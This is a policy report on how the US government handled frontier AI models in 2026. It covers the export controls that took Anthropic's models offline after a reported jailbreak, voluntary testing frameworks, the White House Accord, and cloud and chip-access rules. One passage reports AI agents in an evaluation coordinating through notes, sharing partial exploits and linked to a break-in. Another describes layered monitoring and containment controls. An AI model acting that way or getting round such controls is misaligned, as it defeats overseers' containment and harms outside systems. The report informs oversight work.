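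The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, and White House officials described the export controls to Politico as a last resort. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm Washington time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Amodei argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

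Both accounts may be partly true. Sacks wrote that officials would have accepted a fix, but Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so by the afternoon its only way to comply was to withdraw the models. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by then, and it did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access, and called the company "overly confident".

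Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Besides the military-intelligence rule, Lutnick cited a power in the 2018 Act to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, but *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

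Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone but kept its other models running. Users lost access by about 10 pm, roughly a day after Amazon's call. Senior technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, and the company's experts met officials almost every day. On Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

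On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the US House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), requesting answers by 26 June. They asked which tests the order relied on, whether other models had the same ability, when officials first told Anthropic of their concern, and what would persuade them to restore access. They also asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler's later answer about interagency review fits the military-intelligence rule but does not address this last question, which concerns the other legal ground.

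On 23 June the litigation-technology company Legion, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority.

The department eased the order three days later. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their talks had "yielded significant progress" and that listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the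 list "at any time". Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, thought the letter left unanswered the larger questions about using export controls this way (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had retrained its classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July in Anthropic's own apps and API, and the cloud platforms were to follow. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations at first. The licence requirement had ended, but Anthropic was still working with the government on when its other partners could regain access.

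Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's announcement, which mentions no nationality checks. Some websites wrongly report that it returned on 18 June with such checks. The House letter of 18 June refers to the model's "continued unavailability", and Lutnick's letter of 26 June left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

### What Anthropic agreed to

According to Sobhan, Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick added that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

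Anthropic published its own, more detailed list the same day. It promised early access to important new models and technical staff to work alongside government testers. It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, give them new safeguards to test, and send them its reports on attackers before publication. It would also set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, provide computing power for government tests, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

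Anthropic promised to develop a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the most severe cases, such as an attack in progress on a power grid or a banking system, it would start to deploy countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also promised that a new team would watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

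Much of this extends testing that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years, and Anthropic might have offered some of it anyway. But the company cannot drop these promises as easily as ordinary voluntary ones, because Lutnick can reimpose the controls. The published terms have few deadlines and no clear test of compliance, so the Commerce Department can largely decide whether Anthropic has kept its word. The law firm Spencer Fane called the outcome a ceasefire in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic also had a financial reason to cooperate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) noted that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the sale.

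On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Supporters of the June order can reasonably count this as evidence that it changed behaviour beyond Anthropic. People who want published rules worry about the same episode, because the government got a second company to restrict its model without a formal order that anyone could challenge. One person familiar with the Anthropic order described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

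### The Defense Production Act

In addition to restricting supply through export controls, the government can compel it through the Defense Production Act of 1950. The president can require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. In March 2020, President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. The Act also lets the government allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, pay companies to expand production, and demand information from them.

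President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information powers in his executive order of October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The companies had to report how they protected the training process and the weights, along with the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

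In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule. The reporting scheme had taken effect without a new act of Congress, but that also meant the next president could end it without one.

The Act came up again in the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned the company that he might use the Act to obtain Claude without restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. He also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and did so three days later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the two threats were inconsistent,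 because using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide whether it would have worked. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or orders something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were part of its terms, and that a model retrained to ignore them would be a new product. But the department can override such refusals, and courts usually defer to the government on national defence.

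The Act is poorly suited to suspending a model because Congress designed it to get things made and delivered. Its powers to gather information could be more useful in an emergency, since officials might be able to demand a company's test results and logs before deciding whether to shut a model down, instead of relying on what a competitor tells them.

### Speed and unpublished reasons

Officials stopped Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's call, whereas Italy's data protection authority took ten days to act after the ChatGPT bug. If a foreign intelligence service had been using Fable 5 to attack American networks, a day's delay could have mattered a great deal.

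Urgency can justify acting before giving reasons, but the order lasted 18 days, and in that time the public learned about the government's case mainly from leaked letters, anonymous officials and Sacks's post. Italy's authority, by contrast, published its conditions for ChatGPT's return 12 days after its order. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that the department had "worked diligently" and addressed its concerns in just two weeks. That is quick for a negotiation with a large company, but it was also enough time to publish a short explanation.

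The argument for keeping some facts secret is stronger, since a full account of a jailbreak would help others copy it. But Anthropic described the technique in general terms on the first evening, saying that the user had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Officials could have published at least that much, along with the kind of harm they feared and what Anthropic had to do to restore access. They could have given Congress the classified details in private, as the House members suggested.

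Five Democrats in the US Senate (2026) made a similar proposal on 3 August. They accepted that the government must be able to act quickly against genuine risks, but asked the administration to set standards for emergency action. They also asked how a company would receive notice, submit technical evidence and appeal.

Kessler's testimony makes the lack of published evidence harder to defend. He told the House that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. If CAISI examined the jailbreak before the letter went out, it had less than a day to do so, but officials could still have released a summary of its findings. If it did not, the order relied heavily on reports from Amazon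 and other companies. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

In August, the California court ruled for Anthropic in the separate case about the supply-chain-risk designation. It held that officials cannot act without notice merely by invoking national security. They may do so in a real emergency, for example when a warning would let a suspected terrorist group move its money before they freeze it. Otherwise they must notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond in writing.

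That ruling did not decide whether the export order was lawful, but its reasoning helps test the argument from speed. Warning Anthropic could not have made the danger worse, and officials had already warned it by phone. They could have sent the company the Amazon report during those calls and asked for a written reply within hours. If attackers were already using the jailbreak, the government could still have ordered the suspension first and sent the evidence that night.

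Keeping the reasons private also weakens the deterrent that Kessler described, because other companies cannot tell what they need to avoid. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, but did not say publicly how that level would be measured. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with officials. A company that finds a weakness in its own model may hesitate to report it if doing so could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

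BIS could make its standards clearer without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has worked out which technical features make a model dangerous, it could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet permanently placed on the export list. Developers would then know in advance what might trigger a restriction. Kessler told the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But when asked whether the administration would publish industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he replied, "I think that’s going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). In 2022, BIS issued a public rule about six weeks after it suddenly restricted Nvidia's chips.

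## The case for voluntary testing, audits and commitments

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had been letting government testers examine its models for nearly two years, though no law required it. Supporters of voluntary arrangements think officials gain more from such cooperation than from orders. The developer knows best how its model behaves, where the safeguards are weak and what the next version will be able to do. It can tell officials these things before the release if the relationship is good, but if it expects to face them in court, it will have lawyers check every document first.

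The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, already does the necessary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it early access to their models since 2024. The institute supports a proposal for companies to send CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before launch, which would require no new law.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. According to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, government evaluators can test versions of the models with reduced safeguards and work in classified environments. Reduced safeguards are useful because an official with an ordinary customer account would mostly see the model refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals are little evidence of what it could do after a jailbreak.

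Cooperation can also get faults fixed quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By contrast, the EU's AI Office was still studying the July break-ins in December 2026.

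Supporters also argue that lenient terms keep AI development in the United States. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models. Losing time and customers is a reasonable worry, but it is less clear that developers would move abroad. They depend on American data centres, staff and investors, and Congress could apply a law to any model offered in the country, as the EU does.

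### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump set out a voluntary system in an executive order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, 60 days to design the system with other agencies. It was supposed to work as follows:

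1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for a model's hacking ability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
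4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that planned to release it to partners on 1 October could give officials access on 1 September. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have the model before the public does.

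A draft from May would have given the government access to AI models for up to 90 days before their public release. Some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported that the time would let the Pentagon secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws. A shorter period leaves less time for that work but delays the developer less if the model turns out to be safe.

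The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws might never reach the threshold. Anthropic's proposed law would require tests for both dangers.

The order also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. If several companies use AI to scan the same widely used program without coordinating, its maintainers might receive hundreds of overlapping reports and spend days on minor faults while a serious one goes unfixed. CISA was to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

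One clause of the order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Just Security points out that such a requirement would have legally needed a new statute or an existing power that the order did not invoke. But another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used ten days later. A developer could therefore follow the voluntary process and still receive a binding order.

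Companies may also have practical reasons to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, note that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but warn that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner.

### The unpublished framework

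The White House said officials had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but it did not publish the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with a group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

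*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. There is no public list of participants, so outsiders cannot check which companies have formally joined or what each has promised.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the framework's main terms, based on accounts from people briefed on the text. A covered model must be closed-source (its developer keeps the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. One source said the definition amounted to officials telling developers "you know what I mean". The framework excludes open-weight models and disclaims any restriction on them after release.

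During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access for employees. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They have asked for models as close as possible to release, so their findings should apply to the product customers get.

But this timing leaves out much of the period when a model is inside the company. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced their models' break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when AI agents struggled with security tasks in the evaluation of an unreleased model. The agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and later shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A review that begins a month before launch could easily start after such an incident. The framework also has no process for companies to report these incidents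 publicly.

The secrecy has drawn criticism from groups that disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote on X, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." In September it joined other groups in a letter asking Trump to release the text (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. By early September, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

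Officials have a good argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hacker could use the results to choose the most useful model. Neither risk is a reason to hide the length of a review, the agencies involved or the way a company can dispute a finding. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

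Smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and some companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. On 13 October, when the framework was still unpublished, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access to test models before release.

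### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

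Suppose a company wants to stop a model from reaching the internet during a hacking test. Its engineers would block the connection and set an alarm. The internal team would confirm that both were switched on, and the auditor might try to get past them. If the auditor succeeded, the board committee would have to make sure someone fixed the fault. Several recent break-ins happened because test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, so even simple checks like these could have helped.

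The accord is broader than the August framework because it covers training and includes biological and chemical risks. But it does not bind every company that runs the models. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed it, although Amazon runs Claude for customers of its Bedrock service.

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published deadlines after the six companies met its AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

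| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check progress |

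A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since the audit itself has no completion date. An auditor's access and methods will heavily affect what it can detect. The minimum standards are also internal to each company, so two companies could meet the January deadline with very different safeguards.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor might face a claim under ordinary consumer protection law, but one that openly missed a deadline would probably suffer only embarrassment, unless officials used some other power against it. The signatories accepted that laws might eventually be needed. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were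 "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is another set of promises without penalties. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

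### How companies kept earlier promises

The Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights, letting outsiders report vulnerabilities and publishing the models' capabilities and limits.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric for each promise. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. This promise is especially important for hosted models, because a provider can no longer withdraw a model once someone has stolen its weights.

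The scores measure disclosure, so they may understate what companies did. A company with excellent security that keeps the details private would get the same zero as one with no security. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full description of the defences would help a thief. But it also keeps the public from telling which companies are careful, so the researchers want commitments to come with verifiable disclosures. The study also cannot show how much the promises changed behaviour. OpenAI, for example, had published the results of safety tests on GPT-4 four months before it signed.

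At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea in 2023, so the commitments helped spread a practice that hardly existed before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, though several signatories are not among them.

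The policies also vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could improve considerably by copying their competitors. The grades are for written plans, and a company might do better or worse in practice.

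Disputes over whether a company has kept a voluntary commitment can be hard to settle. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its safety information at the same time. Google said it was honouring its commitments. No regulator had the job of deciding who was right, and the model stayed available throughout.

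### Promises made under threat

Critics of the Trump administration's system doubt that companies are free to refuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because officials had already forced Anthropic's models offline. The center often criticizes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar argument. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June executive order as an involuntary approval system in practice.

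Their best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to open to everyone before the government asked for a limited launch. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had waited for permission before selling the model broadly, much as it would have under a licence.

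The threat may not have caused all of this cooperation. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI and Anthropic had also shared models with CAISI for almost two years by then, and the other three companies signed their agreements in May. The companies may have wanted free expert testing, good relations with a large customer, or protection from blame if something went wrong. Another source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

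The system would be easier to call voluntary if a company had refused a request, released its model on schedule and suffered no consequences. In the closest case, however, Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June and received a binding order the same afternoon. That dispute concerned a reported jailbreak in a model already on sale, so a company that only declined an early review might fare better. But a developer with billions of dollars at stake has little reason to risk refusing.

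Pressure probably affects some promises more than others. Amodei had called for mandatory tests before the accord, so it seems unlikely that the White House forced Anthropic to accept an outside auditor. OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted, which is better evidence of coercion.

A threat can also make a promise more useful, since a company is more likely to keep a promise if it would be penalized for breaking it. The EU relies on this when it settles with companies that might otherwise be fined, but a statute limits what the Commission can demand, and the settlement is legally binding. In the American system, officials can ask for changes that no published rule mentions, and a company that agrees has no formal order to challenge in court. The Center for American Progress suggests that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content or give one party's campaign early access.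 It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

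## The case for acting through cloud hosts, payment firms and app stores

Voluntary commitments have little effect on an AI company that refuses to cooperate or operates from abroad. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. But Italians were downloading its chatbot from Apple's and Google's app stores, and both companies have staff and revenue in Italy and normally obey Italian regulators.

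Supporters want governments to make more use of intermediaries, the companies between an AI provider and its users or inputs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell more than half of the world's rented cloud computing. Outside China, Apple and Google control nearly all smartphone app distribution, and Visa and Mastercard dominate card payments. These companies already know who pays them and can close an account the same day. A regulator would need years to build the same systems and would still have no way to switch off a server abroad.

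### Cloud providers as record keepers and enforcers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for cloud computing in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They describe four roles for a company that rents out computing power:

1. As a securer, it protects the weights and other data in its data centres from theft.
2. As a record keeper, it documents who its customers are and how much computing power they use.
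3. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are following the rules, for example by comparing a reported training run with its own records.
4. As an enforcer, it limits or ends service to a customer that breaks them.

Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second but averages 40% of that speed. The total is about 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times the threshold above which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk. The provider can make this estimate without reading any of the customer's data.

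It is harder to tell what customers use the chips for. Training usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while the work of answering users' requests rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues think providers could often distinguish the two from such signals, but that more detailed checks need further research. A customer could also split a training run between several providers so that each saw only part of it, though a government that received reports from all of them might notice.

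Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed the identity checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to make cloud companies find out who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, as banks must, when those customers use enough computing power to build a frontier model. The government would set that threshold with the industry and adjust it as technology changed. They argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

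American financial institutions file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. This is partly because a bank risks a penalty for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer. A high reporting threshold would help to avoid this problem for AI, since few customers rent thousands of advanced chips.

Cloud companies have already acted as enforcers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for about five weeks until it found another host. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's content, so a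 provider can sometimes find enough evidence without breaking its privacy promises.

But a cloud company that fears a penalty may cut off more than it needs to. In July 2025, days after the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended services to the refiner. Nayara said that it was an Indian company and that neither Indian nor US law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara sued.

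### The unfinished customer identification rule

The US government came close to adopting a version of the know-your-customer proposal. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The main concern was hackers who rented American servers to hide where their attacks came from. President Biden's executive order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers that trained powerful models.

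The department combined both in a rule it proposed in January 2024. Each US cloud company would have had to run a customer identification programme, collecting every foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses, and identifying the account's ultimate owners. Foreign resellers of its services would have had to do the same, and the company would have had to drop any that did not. It would also have had to report any foreign customer's training run that could produce a model useful for serious cyberattacks. The department could have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries.

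The rule would have affected American customers too, because a company has to check everyone to find out who is foreign. It would also have missed a hacker using a stolen American identity, though the payment records might have helped investigators afterwards.

The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the AI training reports. His own 2021 order, under which the identity checks had been in preparation for four years, stayed in place.

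### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS took a different approach in a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips, even for their data centres outside China, and BIS (2026) had reminded exporters of this in guidance dated 31 May. But Chinese companies could rent the same chips. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules.

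The new rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that gives certain foreign companies a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

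The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", so coverage depends on where the customer is headquartered. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead described it as covering data centres located in embargoed countries. However, a data centre inside the United States seems to fall outside the rule, because nobody has exported its chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS control remote access itself.

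"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840, the figure in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*.

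Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents H200s to a Chinese company in servers of eight chips each. With 94 servers, the company has 752 chips and an aggregate TPP of 752 × 15,840 = 11,911,680, just below the threshold. One more server brings the total to 760 chips and 12,038,400, so the operator needs a licence. The operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by putting 400 chips in each of two buildings and running them as a single system, because the rule adds together the TPP of "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

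The threshold of 12 million TPP is low for training a frontier model. At 16 bits per operation, it equals a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A customer averaging 40% of that peak would need about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and leading developers use many more operations than that. A Chinese start-up could still rent enough computing power for smaller models without anyone needing a licence.

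The rule also covers changes after a sale. The owner or operator of a data centre that bought chips for European customers will need a licence to later rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Owners and operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see.

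A second part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. The exemption gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local cloud companies. It could also make later controls easier to enforce, since more of the computing power in these countries would belong to companies that US officials can reach directly.

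### Doubts about enforcement

BIS depends on the data centres and exporters to find out who their customers are. The rule requires them to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but a Chinese company might rent through a firm that looks independent, or use several unconnected data centres. The rental requires a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. In export law, knowledge includes deliberately ignoring warning signs, but officials still have to show that the signs were there.

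The intermediary may also break the rules itself. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips, and Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. A government that relies on data centres to police their customers also has to check the data centres. It has to check most of them from abroad, with help from local authorities that may want the investment.

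The recommender exemption is also difficult to apply because a social media company can use the same chips to choose videos and to train a language model. The operator may have to tell which of these its customer is doing. Heim and colleagues' technical signals might help, although both jobs can involve training large models.

The main threat to a data centre operator that disobeys is losing access to new American chips, which matters mainly if the company plans to expand. Officials can also prosecute violations or blacklist the companies involved. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties. Brazil or Malaysia might respond by checking data centres more carefully, or by buying Chinese chips.

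BIS seemed keen to point out that others were responsible for the policy, saying in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still have to process the licences and investigate violations. Its earlier decisions also complicate the message, because in January 2026 BIS had made it easier for buyers in China to get a licence for the H200 itself.

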